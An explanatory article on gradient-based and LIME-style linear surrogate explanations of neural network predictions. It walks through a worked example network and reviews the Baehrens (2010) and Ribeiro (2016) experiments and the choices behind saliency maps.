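# Gradient explanations and linear surrogate explanations of neural networks

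## What are gradient explanations and linear surrogate explanations?

Gradient explanations and linear surrogate explanations are two ways to explain a single output of a neural network in terms of the input that produced it. Both assign a number to each part of the input, such as each pixel or patch of a photograph, each word of a text, or each entry in a medical record. In a gradient explanation, each number is the rate at which the output changes when that part of the input changes slightly. A linear surrogate explanation takes its numbers from a second, much simpler model, which an analyst fits to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input.

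People use such lists to check whether a model reaches its answers for acceptable reasons. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a competition-winning image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark. Many of the horse photographs in the dataset had one, and neither organisers nor participants had noticed for years.

### A classifier as a function

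A classifier assigns each input to a class, such as "cat" or "dog". It receives the input as a row of numbers, x = (x1, …, xd), called *features*. These might be the pixel values of an image or the columns of a table of loan applications. Training fixes the network's internal numbers, after which the network is a function from features to scores. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) starts from this abstraction and interprets the score as the amount of evidence for or against a class. A deep network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, then applies a simple curved or bent function to each sum.

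The raw score for a class is its *logit*, which may be any real number, positive or negative. For a yes-or-no question, a function named the sigmoid converts the logit z into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 3 gives 0.953 and a logit of 5 gives 0.993. (With more than two classes, the softmax function does the same job: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total.)

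It matters whether an explanation is about the logit z or the probability, because the sigmoid flattens out at both ends. Raising z from 0 to 1 lifts the probability from 0.5 to 0.73, while raising it from 5 to 6 lifts the probability only from 0.993 to 0.998. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that assign numbers to features, explains the logit of one class, while *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the best-known surrogate method, explains the probability.

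### Partial derivatives, gradients and linear models

A *partial derivative* measures how fast an output changes with one feature while all the others stay fixed. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook, give an example with a photograph of a cat. One colour value of one pixel goes up from 232 to 233, and the network's cat score drops from 96.5% to 96.4%. Dividing the change in output by the change in the feature gives −0.1 percentage points per unit of colour. A step of one whole unit is rather coarse. As the step δ shrinks towards zero, the ratio settles on the partial derivative:

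∂f/∂xi ≈ [f(x with δ added to xi) − f(x)] / δ

The *gradient* is the list of all these partial derivatives at one input, one per feature. With two features, we can picture the output as the height of a landscape above a map whose two directions are x1 and x2. If the landscape is smooth at some point, a flat sheet can rest against it there, and the gradient consists of the sheet's slopes in those two directions. This sheet is the tangent plane, and a function is *differentiable* at a point where it has one. The tangent plane approximates the landscape very well near the point of contact but may approximate it very badly farther away.

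A *linear model* is a landscape that is flat (though usually tilted) everywhere. It has the form

g(x) = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wd·xd

where the w's are its *weights* and b is a constant. Suppose a lender scores applicants by 1 + 0.5 × income − 2 × missed payments, with income in tens of thousands of euros. One more missed payment costs any applicant 2 points, whatever else is in the file. Someone with an income of 6 and one missed payment scores 1 + 3 − 2 = 2.

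Mucsányi and colleagues distinguish a feature's *sensitivity* from its *contribution*. The weight, −2, is the sensitivity, or how fast the score changes with the number of missed payments. The contribution is the weight times the feature's value, relative to a value of zero. For an applicant with no missed payments, the contribution is 0, though the score is just as sensitive to missed payments as it is for anyone else. The size of a weight also depends on the feature's units. If the lender recorded income in single euros, its weight would shrink from 0.5 to 0.00005 and every applicant's score would stay the same. Mucsányi and colleagues accept the size of a weight as a measure of importance only when the features share a scale and are uncorrelated.

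The gradient of a linear model with respect to its input is the model's weights, so it is the same at every input, while the gradient of a nonlinear network generally varies from one input to another.

### Explaining one prediction

A rejected loan applicant who asks why wants to know what in her own file counted against her. An explanation of that one decision is *local*, while an explanation of how the model behaves over all inputs is *global*. The ISO/IEC technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) also divides after-the-fact explanation methods into local and global.

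Global and local explanations can't replace each other. One global technique searches for the input that maximizes a class score, which yields a kind of ideal example of the class. Samek and colleagues point out that this example is of little use to someone who wants to know which features counted for and against a borderline case. Ribeiro and colleagues add that a feature may matter a great deal across the whole model and not at all near one input, or the other way round.

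"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, illustrates a local explanation with a patient whom a model has classified as having flu. The explanation is a short weighted list in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare the list with her medical knowledge and decide whether to rely on the prediction. The list describes the model, not the illness, so if the model is wrong about flu, a correct explanation of it will contain the same mistake.

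Sarpong and Commey use "attribution" to mean one real number per feature for one prediction, which is the kind of explanation discussed here. "Explanation" is a broader term that also covers decision rules, similar past cases and descriptions of what would have changed the outcome.

### The two kinds, and what each requires

A gradient explanation is the gradient of one network output, usually a logit, at the input being explained. It is computed from the network itself, so it doesn't require a second model. It gives one number for each input feature, and these numbers are exact for vanishingly small changes to the input. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has 50,176 pixels, so people seldom read the numbers one by one. Instead, they draw them over the image as a *saliency map*, which is brightest where the output is most sensitive. Gradient explanations of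 classifiers have been in the literature since 2010.

A linear surrogate is a linear model that approximates the network around one input. The analyst makes altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, and runs the network on each copy. The analyst then finds the linear model whose outputs are closest to the network's, and uses its weights as the explanation. The *neighbourhood* is how far the analyst lets the copies differ from the original. The analyst also chooses the units that the weights refer to, which need not be the network's features. For example, a unit can be "the word *excellent* is present" even if the network works on long strings of numbers that encode words. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, keeps only a handful of nonzero weights so that a person can read them.

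A gradient explanation needs a function with usable slopes. In practice it also needs access to the network's internals, because software computes the gradient by working backwards through the layers. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, doesn't meet the first requirement. Its output is flat nearly everywhere, with sudden jumps, so its partial derivatives are zero wherever they exist. A linear surrogate needs only the model's inputs and outputs, and Ribeiro and colleagues argued that any explanation method should work under this condition. They applied LIME to both random forests and neural networks, and their definition allows a yes-or-no output in place of a probability. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), a paper on a newer gradient method, also distinguishes gradient methods, which use internal information, from LIME,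 which uses only input-output access.

This distinction is not completely sharp, because someone without access to the internals can still estimate a gradient by changing each feature slightly in turn and measuring how the output changes. Mucsányi and colleagues count one run of the network per feature plus one for the original input. That makes 50,177 runs for the image above if each pixel counts as a single feature, while someone with access to the internals needs only one forward and one backward pass. Estimating the gradient this way also requires an output precise enough to show the effect of a small change, and an input that can be changed by small amounts, which a word can't be.

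Access has become a practical problem with large language models, many of which outsiders can reach only through a company's interface. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, separate methods that need gradients or other internal values, methods that need logits, and the case where the user gets text and nothing else. Text alone rules out the gradient, and it makes trouble for a linear surrogate too: fitting one requires a number for each altered copy, so somebody must first decide how to turn a written answer into a score. (Their own solution is to train a separate network that scores how well a response fits a prompt.)

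### Faithfulness and interpretability

The *faithfulness* of an explanation is how well it agrees with what the network computes. Its *interpretability* is whether a given user can understand it and draw correct conclusions from it. An explanation can have either property without the other.

Suppose a hospital's network predicts flu from the patient's ID number because the numbers happened to correlate with the diagnoses in the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset with a strong correlation of this kind. An explanation that lists "sneezing, headache" as the reasons is clear to a doctor but false. A printout of every weight in the network, with the rule for combining them, is accurate because it describes the network completely, but no doctor would be able to find the ID number in it. An explanation that lists "patient ID" would be both faithful and interpretable.

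NIST, the United States standards agency, uses other names for the same pair. Its report *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) calls an explanation "meaningful" if its intended recipients understand it, and lists "explanation accuracy" as a separate principle. It notes that the two can conflict, because adding detail makes an explanation more accurate but harder for some readers to understand. Interpretability also depends on the reader. A specialist may understand a small diagram of probabilities, while a layperson needs a few weighted words.

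In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by whether it looks right. People who already knew how the model reached its output would not need an explanation, and people who don't know can only report how convincing they find it. Jacovi and Goldberg call this convincingness "plausibility".

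A measurable benefit to users doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. For example, a hypothetical system could highlight words in a text as the supposed reasons for a prediction, choosing random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

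Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simpler than the network must lose something, so it will always be wrong on some input. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Researchers can't measure this directly, so they rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with conclusions that can change from one task or model to the next.

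### The example network

With a small enough network the problem goes away, because anyone can compare an explanation with the formula. The following network has two features, x1 and x2, and one output, and it serves as the running example from here on:

z = 4·ReLU(x1) − 4·ReLU(x1 − 1) + ReLU(x2)

ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. Its graph is flat at zero for negative inputs and rises with a slope of 1 for positive inputs, with a corner at 0. These corners make the network nonlinear. Without the three ReLUs, the formula would simplify to 4 + x2.

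The three ReLU terms form the network's single *hidden layer*, called "hidden" because their values are neither input nor output. The output combines these values with weights 4, −4 and 1. For the input to explain, x = (2, 1), the hidden values are 2, 1 and 1, so the logit is z = 8 − 4 + 1 = 5, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.993.

The first two terms deserve a closer look, since both depend on x1. While x1 is negative, both are zero. Between 0 and 1 only the first is active, and z climbs by 4 for every unit of x1. Once x1 passes 1, the second term starts to subtract exactly as fast as the first one adds, and z stops rising. With x2 held at 1, the values are:

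| x1 | 4·ReLU(x1) | −4·ReLU(x1 − 1) | ReLU(x2) | Logit z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 8 | −4 | 1 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 3 | 12 | −8 | 1 | 5 | 0.993 |

For positive x2, the logit rises by 1 for every unit increase in x2, without the ceiling that limits the first feature's effect. The surface has creases at x1 = 0, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and it has no tangent plane along them. The point (2, 1) lies on none of them, so the network is differentiable there.

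## Why was a fitted linear model proposed in place of the gradient?

LIME was partly a reply to *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2010), which proposed explaining a single decision of any classifier by the gradient of the class probability at that input. Most methods at the time only listed the features that matter over a whole dataset. Such a list can hide a feature that pushes some cases towards a class and others away from it, because the two effects cancel out. For classifiers without a usable probability, Baehrens and colleagues suggested building an imitation of the classifier and taking the imitation's gradient instead. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016, they criticised gradient explanations in general, but the only gradient they tested was the imitation's.

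### The classifier's own gradient and the gradient of an imitation

Suppose a classifier outputs a probability p(x) that the input x belongs to some class. The simpler of the two constructions explains the output at an input x0 with the gradient of p at x0. This is an ordinary gradient explanation that uses the probability instead of the logit. Baehrens and colleagues remark that this explanation follows the model "precisely by definition".

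Many classifiers of the time did not output such a probability. A support vector machine (SVM), for example, draws a boundary between two classes and outputs a score whose sign gives the class. With a common choice of settings, this score fades towards zero far from the training data, so its gradient points the wrong way on the outer side of a cluster. Other classifiers output only a label, whose gradient is zero wherever it is defined.

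For these cases, Baehrens and colleagues used a *Parzen-window classifier*, which judges an input by the labels of the known points near it. They run the original classifier on the training points and record its labels. Then they centre a bell-shaped bump of width σ on each point. The imitation's probability for class c at an input x is the share of the total bump height at x that comes from points with label c:

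p̂(c | x) = [sum of k(x − xi) over points labelled c] / [sum of k(x − xi) over all points]

where k(u) = e^(−|u|² / 2σ²). They choose σ so that the imitation and the original disagree on as few labels as possible. Because p̂ is smooth, it has a gradient everywhere, and this gradient serves as the explanation. (They differentiate the probability of *leaving* the assigned class, so here a positive entry means that raising the feature counts against the current label.)

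For example, a classifier with one feature might assign class A below 1 and class B above 1, with two training points, at 0 and 2. With σ = 1, the imitation gives the input 0.5 a probability of 0.27 for class B, and the slope there is 0.39. With σ = 0.5, the probability is 0.02 and the slope is 0.14. With σ = 0.25, the slope is about 0.000004. All three imitations put the boundary at exactly 1, so they all reproduce the classifier's labels perfectly, and the labels alone cannot be used to choose between the slopes.

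The imitation is fitted only to the labels that the original classifier assigns. Baehrens and colleagues note that two classifiers that agree on all labels therefore get identical explanations by this method. This holds even if the probability from one rises gradually towards the boundary while the probability from the other jumps. The imitation is thus itself a surrogate, a second model that an analyst fits to the outputs of the first. It is nonlinear and covers the whole dataset rather than the surroundings of one input, but its gradient describes the original classifier only to the extent that the imitation is accurate.

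### Flowers, digits and molecules

Two of the paper's three applications to real data use the imitation. One uses a classic dataset of 150 iris flowers, with four measurements each, to distinguish the species *versicolor* from two others, *setosa* and *virginica*. The classifier finds the four most similar known flowers and takes their majority label. The gradients attribute the decision mainly to the petals, but in opposite directions, because *setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor*, while *virginica* has larger ones. A global list of important features could show that petals matter, but not these opposite directions.

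The other is a set of handwritten digits, with an SVM that separates twos from eights. Each image has 16 by 16 pixels, so an explanation has 256 entries, which Baehrens and colleagues displayed as an image. They trained the SVM on 100 digits and tested it on another 100, where its error rate was 5%. The Parzen imitation disagreed with the SVM on 2% of the test digits. To see what a gradient meant, they added it to the digit in equal steps and looked at the results. For many of the training twos, the gradient contained the strokes needed to complete an eight, and adding them turned the two into an eight. One "two" in the data was really a dash included by mistake, but its gradient still showed sensibly what to add and remove.

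The results were less clean for the eights, which often didn't reach the shape of a two, and for the test digits, whose gradients were fainter. This may be partly because the artificial digits follow the direction computed at the starting point, which isn't updated along the way, while the gradient only describes small steps. The results were also judged by eye. A stroke that would complete an eight looks like a good reason, but the experiment included no independent check that the SVM responds to that stroke.

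In the third and most substantial application, Baehrens and colleagues used the model's own gradient to explain predictions of whether a chemical compound causes mutations, an important question in drug design. The data were laboratory results for 6,512 compounds, each described by 142 features that count how often particular molecular substructures occur in it. The classifier was a Gaussian process, which outputs a probability with an exact formula for its derivative. They trained it on 2,000 compounds and computed one gradient for each of the remaining 4,512.

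Chemists already knew some substructures that make compounds mutagenic and some that counteract the effect. Baehrens and colleagues averaged the gradients over the test compounds and ranked the 142 features by the result:

| Substructures known to chemists | Where they ranked among 142 features |
|---|---|
| Nine of ten that promote mutations | near the top, mean rank 19 |
| The tenth, aromatic nitrosamine | rank 81 |
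| Five that counteract mutations | near the bottom, mean rank 138 |

Baehrens and colleagues attribute the exception to how few compounds in the data contain aromatic nitrosamine. If they are right, the gradient described the model accurately, but the model hadn't learned the effect.

The average is a global summary, but single gradients can also show how groups of molecules differ. One such group is steroids, a family that includes many hormones. The epoxide substructure generally promotes mutations, and almost all non-steroid compounds containing it had positive gradients for it, while almost all steroids containing it had gradients just below zero. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to the epoxide effect, but nobody had given the model this rule. The gradients also suggested that steroids have a weaker immunity to the effect of aliphatic nitrosamine, a finding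 Baehrens and colleagues believed was new to the literature.

This is good evidence that a gradient can reveal real structure in a model that predicts well. It is weaker evidence about individual explanations, because the checks compare whole distributions of gradients with textbook chemistry. The features are also whole-number counts, such as the number of epoxide groups in a molecule, while a gradient describes the effect of a very small change. Baehrens and colleagues read a positive slope as the effect of adding a group, which is correct only if the probability keeps rising over the whole step.

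### Where the gradient vanishes

The 2010 paper described a weakness of gradient explanations that later became a standard objection. In its example, three clusters of points lie in a row, and the middle cluster belongs to a different class from the other two. The probability of the correct class peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the slope there is zero in every direction. The explanation is therefore all zeros, although a move to the left or right would soon change the class. The second derivatives can still show which direction matters, but they are also zero if the probability is completely flat. Baehrens and colleagues conceded that a gradient gives no meaningful explanation in that case.

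The imitation can avoid this problem if it matches the classifier less closely. In one illustration, Baehrens and colleagues chose σ to match an SVM's labels as closely as possible and got zero vectors throughout the interior of each class. They considered a larger σ more useful in practice, because the interior vectors then pointed towards the border, but with σ larger still, some vectors pointed the wrong way. The analyst therefore has to choose σ both to match the classifier and to give the imitation a visible slope where the classifier has none. Where the classifier is flat, the slope of an imitation with a wide σ gives the user some information about how the classes lie around the input, but it is no longer the classifier's rate of change there.

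### The objections of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues cite this paper when they say that a gradient vector "may or may not be interpretable". They also grant that it captures an intuition about locality similar to LIME's. Both sides therefore agreed that an explanation should describe how the model behaves near one input, but they disagreed about what form it should take and whether gradients actually describe that local behavior.

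One complaint is that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand why the model made it, even if the explanation lists every number. Ribeiro and colleagues direct this complaint equally at gradients and at linear models with thousands of nonzero weights. They add that the features themselves may mean nothing to a person. Many text classifiers receive each word as an *embedding*, a list of numbers learned from large amounts of text, and a slope with respect to the 57th number in that list is no help to anyone. LIME avoids both problems by giving a short list of weights on words or image patches.

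They also object that gradients are hard to read for confident predictions, where they are close to zero. With a sigmoid output, the gradient of the probability p equals the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. In the example network at x = (2, 1), where p = 0.993, this factor is 0.0066. The logit has slopes of 0 and 1 there, so the probability has slopes of 0 and 0.0066. At x = (0.5, 1), where p = 0.953, the slopes of the probability are 0.18 and 0.045.

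The last complaint is about faithfulness. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that because these explanations "approximate the original model globally", it is hard for them to stay accurate around any one input, and they cite their own experiments as proof. They describe LIME's task of finding a model that fits only near the input as much more feasible.

### Tests with known answers and simulated users

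The experiments that include a gradient all use text. Ribeiro and colleagues took two sets of 2,000 product reviews, one about books and one about DVDs, and trained classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They compared four ways to explain a prediction with at most ten features:

- LIME, with 15,000 altered copies of the review.
- The gradient of a Parzen imitation, from which they kept the ten largest entries regardless of sign.
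- A greedy method, which removes the most influential word again and again until the prediction flips.
- A random choice of ten features.

To check faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues needed models for which they knew the features behind each prediction. They trained a sparse logistic regression, which is a linear model followed by a sigmoid, and a decision tree, which classifies through a sequence of yes-or-no tests. Both were limited to ten features per prediction. They then measured *recall*, the fraction of the features actually used that an explanation recovered. LIME's recall was above 90% for both models on both datasets. The greedy method did about as well as the Parzen gradient on the logistic regression but much worse on the tree, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction. They describe the Parzen gradient's recall as low overall and attribute this to the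 large number of features in text, which makes the original classifier difficult to approximate.

A second experiment simulated a user who must decide whether to trust a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues randomly declared 25% of the features untrustworthy, as if they were leaked data. A prediction counted as truly untrustworthy if it changed when those features were removed from the review. The simulated user saw only the explanation. With LIME or the Parzen gradient, this user discounted the weights of the bad features and withheld trust if the explanation's own linear prediction then changed. The greedy and random methods supply no weights, so there the user withheld trust as soon as any bad feature appeared in the list. The score is F1, which combines the share of trusted predictions that deserved trust with the share of deserving predictions that received it. It runs from 0 to 100, and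 these are averages over 100 runs:

| Dataset and model | Random | Greedy | Parzen gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, logistic regression | 14.6 | 53.7 | 84.0 | 96.6 |
| Books, nearest neighbours | 14.8 | 47.4 | 87.6 | 94.5 |
| Books, random forest | 14.7 | 45.0 | 94.3 | 96.2 |
| Books, SVM | 14.7 | 53.3 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| DVDs, logistic regression | 14.2 | 52.4 | 87.0 | 96.6 |
| DVDs, nearest neighbours | 14.3 | 58.1 | 81.7 | 91.8 |
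| DVDs, random forest | 14.5 | 46.6 | 94.2 | 96.1 |
| DVDs, SVM | 14.4 | 55.1 | 87.3 | 95.6 |

LIME does best in every row, and Ribeiro and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant. The Parzen gradient is a respectable second, trailing LIME by 1.9 points on the random forests and by 12.6 points at worst. The original table includes no neural networks, and its abbreviation "NN" stands for nearest neighbours.

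The test's design also suits LIME, because it defines trustworthiness by how the prediction changes when words are removed from the review, and LIME fits its linear model to reviews with words removed. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but the test uses it to predict the effect of large ones. That is reasonable if the user cares about deletion, but some of the gap may reflect this difference in what the methods measure rather than a flaw in the gradient.

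The third simulation tested choosing between two models. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features that correlated with the class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests until they had two whose validation accuracies were within 0.1 percentage points of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5 points. The simulated user marked the artificial features that appeared in the explanations and picked the forest with fewer untrustworthy predictions. Over 800 runs, LIME led to the better forest more often than the greedy method did. The Parzen gradient was only slightly better than chance, and Ribeiro and colleagues left it out of the figure.

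### Tests with people

The human studies start from a flaw in a popular dataset of newsgroup messages. An SVM trained to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism gets 94.0% of the test messages right, but LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. The word occurs in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages for each class as a more realistic test, and the SVM's accuracy dropped to 57.3% on these pages. A second SVM, trained after they removed many such features by hand, scored lower on the newsgroup messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

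They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which of the two SVMs would do better in the real world. The workers saw both models' explanations for six messages, with up to six words in each explanation. The explanations came from either LIME or the greedy method, and the messages were either random or chosen to cover the important words. Each of the four combinations was tested with 100 workers. Workers were good at finding the better model in all four, but they did better with LIME than with the greedy method and better with the chosen messages than with random ones. Judging by accuracy on the newsgroup messages alone would have led them to the wrong model.

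In a follow-up, other workers tried to improve the worse SVM. They read LIME explanations for ten messages and marked words the model should ignore. Ribeiro and colleagues then retrained the model without those words. Ten people did the first round. In each of the next two rounds, five new people continued from each existing model, so the third round produced 250 models. Accuracy on the web pages rose over the rounds, though the workers had never seen those pages and had no training in machine learning. Each person took 3.6 minutes per round on average.

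In the paper's best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME explanations.

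| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, and the answers after the explanations were correct. However, the same students answered both times, and there was no control group that looked at the photographs again without explanations. Nearly half had already thought of snow, and repeating the questions may have prompted some of the others. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. The study makes it likely that highlighting image patches helps people notice this kind of flaw. It doesn't show whether a linear surrogate does so better than another way of highlighting, because LIME was the only method tested.

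### The missing comparison

No participants in these studies saw a gradient. The simulations included one, but it was always the gradient of a Parzen imitation of the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues used the imitation because they wanted a method for every kind of model, and decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers have no useful gradients of their own. The experiments therefore compare two surrogates, one fitted to the whole dataset and one fitted around a single input.

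The complaint about global approximation is fair to the Parzen imitation. One value of σ has to serve every input, and the fit rewards agreement on labels, with no regard to the slope anywhere. Ribeiro and colleagues' own diagnosis, that the classifier is hard to approximate in many dimensions, is also about the copy. The complaint doesn't apply to the exact gradient of a neural network. Nothing stands in for the network there, and the slopes are those of the network at the input itself. (They may change a short distance away, which is a different problem from a poor approximation at the input.)

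The recall test shows how much this difference matters. For the logistic regression, the exact gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the model's weights, so among the words of a review it is nonzero for exactly those the model uses. There are at most ten such words, so an explainer that kept them would have recovered them all, for a recall of 100%. On the decision tree, the exact gradient is zero wherever it exists and would have recovered nothing. The Parzen gradient's recall lies between these extremes and can't be used to predict either. A neural network has usable slopes like the logistic regression but is nonlinear like the tree, so we can't tell from either model how a neural network's gradient would have scored.

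In the 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues also applied LIME to a neural network, Google's image classifier Inception, to explain its top three guesses for one photograph: electric guitar, acoustic guitar and Labrador. The patches for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which gave a natural reason for the mistake. But they did not compare these explanations with the gradient or measure their faithfulness, and the judgement that the patches made sense is evidence of what Jacovi and Goldberg later called plausibility. The husky classifier was also partly a neural network, since it was a logistic regression on top of an early layer of Inception. Its exact gradient was therefore available, and a second group of students could have looked at saliency maps. Baehrens and colleagues had not applied either of their constructions to a neural network. The case for replacing a network's gradient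 with a fitted linear model therefore rested on argument, without a direct measurement.

Two of the arguments do carry over. The sigmoid flattens out for confident predictions, so the gradient of the probability is near zero there, whatever produces the logit. Explaining the logit instead removes this problem, because the sigmoid only multiplies every entry of the gradient by the same factor, p(1 − p), which shrinks the entries without changing their order. A flat region inside the network is more serious, because rescaling cannot restore an entry that is zero. In the example network at (2, 1), the slope of the logit with respect to x1 is zero, although lowering x1 from 2 to 0 would cut the logit from 5 to 1.

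The complaint about length also applies to an exact gradient, but anyone can shorten one to its ten largest entries, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the Parzen gradient. Shortening doesn't help if each entry refers to a single pixel or one coordinate of an embedding. Ten pixels out of 50,176 explain very little, so somebody has to combine the numbers into patches or words before a person can use them.

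## How is a gradient explanation computed, and what do its numbers mean?

By the time LIME appeared, researchers were already explaining image classifiers with the exact gradient that its experiments left out. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They started from a linear model, in which the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but near a given image I₀ its score S for a class is approximately linear:

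S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient of S at I₀

A gradient explanation approximates the network near a given input by its tangent plane, whose slopes take the place of a linear model's weights. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest slopes to lie on the object in the image, but that is a guess about how networks behave and doesn't follow from the definition of the gradient.

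### Running the network backwards

The user first chooses an output, usually the logit of the class that the network predicted. A *forward pass* runs the network on the input and stores the values computed in every layer. A *backward pass* then works from the output back to the input. At each layer, it multiplies the slopes it has so far by the layer's weights and the slopes of its ReLUs. Where several routes lead back to the same input feature, it adds the results. Training uses the same procedure, called backpropagation, to calculate how to adjust the weights. An explanation leaves the weights unchanged and continues the calculation back to the input features.

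In the example network at (2, 1), the three ReLUs receive 2, 1 and 1. These numbers are all positive, so each ReLU has a slope of 1. The first feature reaches the output by two routes, with weights 4 and −4, and the second feature by one:

∂z/∂x1 = 4·1 − 4·1 = 0

∂z/∂x2 = 1·1 = 1

The logit gradient is therefore (0, 1). To get the gradient of the probability, we multiply this by the sigmoid's slope, 0.0066, which gives (0, 0.0066). If x1 were 0.5 instead, the second ReLU would receive −0.5 and have a slope of 0, so the negative path would contribute nothing and ∂z/∂x1 would be 4.

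### Logit or probability?

With two classes, this choice only rescales the gradient. A saliency map usually sets its brightness relative to the largest entry, so the map looks the same either way. (There is a limit: in 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 once the logit passes about 17, and the computed gradient of the probability is then zero everywhere.)

With more classes, the choice can change which features stand out, because the softmax makes each probability depend on every logit. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, write out the derivative, which simplifies to

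∂p/∂xi = p(1 − p) · (∂z/∂xi − r)

Here p and z belong to the class being explained, and r is the average slope of the other classes' logits, weighted by their probabilities. As before, the factor p(1 − p) shrinks the gradient when the prediction is confident. The bracket compares the slope of the class's logit with r. If brightening a pixel raises every logit by 2 per unit, the logit's slope is 2 but the probability's slope is 0, because the odds between classes stay the same. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem and suggests subtracting the average over classes from the weights of the last layer.

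Both effects occur in real images. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) examines Grad-CAM, a related method that takes the gradient at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels. When the class to explain was "tiger cat", the logit version wrongly highlighted a boxer dog, while the probability version stayed on the cat. For an axolotl that the network recognised with near certainty, the probability version faded and the logit version highlighted the animal. The proposed remedy is to explain the sum of the logit and the logarithm of the probability.

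Another option is to take the gradient of the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). This gradient is exactly the bracketed term in the formula above, so it still compares the classes but avoids the shrinking. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) argues for log-odds for these reasons, though for a different task, tracing a language model's predictions to its training data.

Simonyan and colleagues used the logit. Their stated reason comes from a companion experiment that generated images to maximise a class score. A probability can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall, and maximising it produced visually poor images. The logit remains the usual choice for plain gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) describes it as the more common one, although it uses the negative log-probability to match its theory of training.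 *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) explains a language model's logits because the softmax's slope approaches zero when the model gives one next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability near 1. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) uses the logit for the plain gradient and the softmax output for a version meant to contrast classes.

### From a vector to a picture

A colour pixel has three features, so showing it as one brightness requires combining three slopes. Suppose the slopes for red, green and blue are 3, −2 and −2. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest magnitude, which gives 3. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) adds the magnitudes, which gives 7. A signed sum gives −1. Depending on the method, the same gradient can make the pixel look like a strong influence of unknown direction or like weak evidence against the class.

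Whether to keep the sign depends on the data. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) recommend signed values for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, so a positive slope means evidence for the digit. In colour photographs they got clearer pictures from absolute values. A white ball on a dark background would have positive slopes and a dark ball on a bright background negative ones, although both are equally good evidence for "ball". But absolute values hide the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. They also found that a few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest, so the map can look almost entirely black unless the display caps these values (they suggest the 99th percentile).

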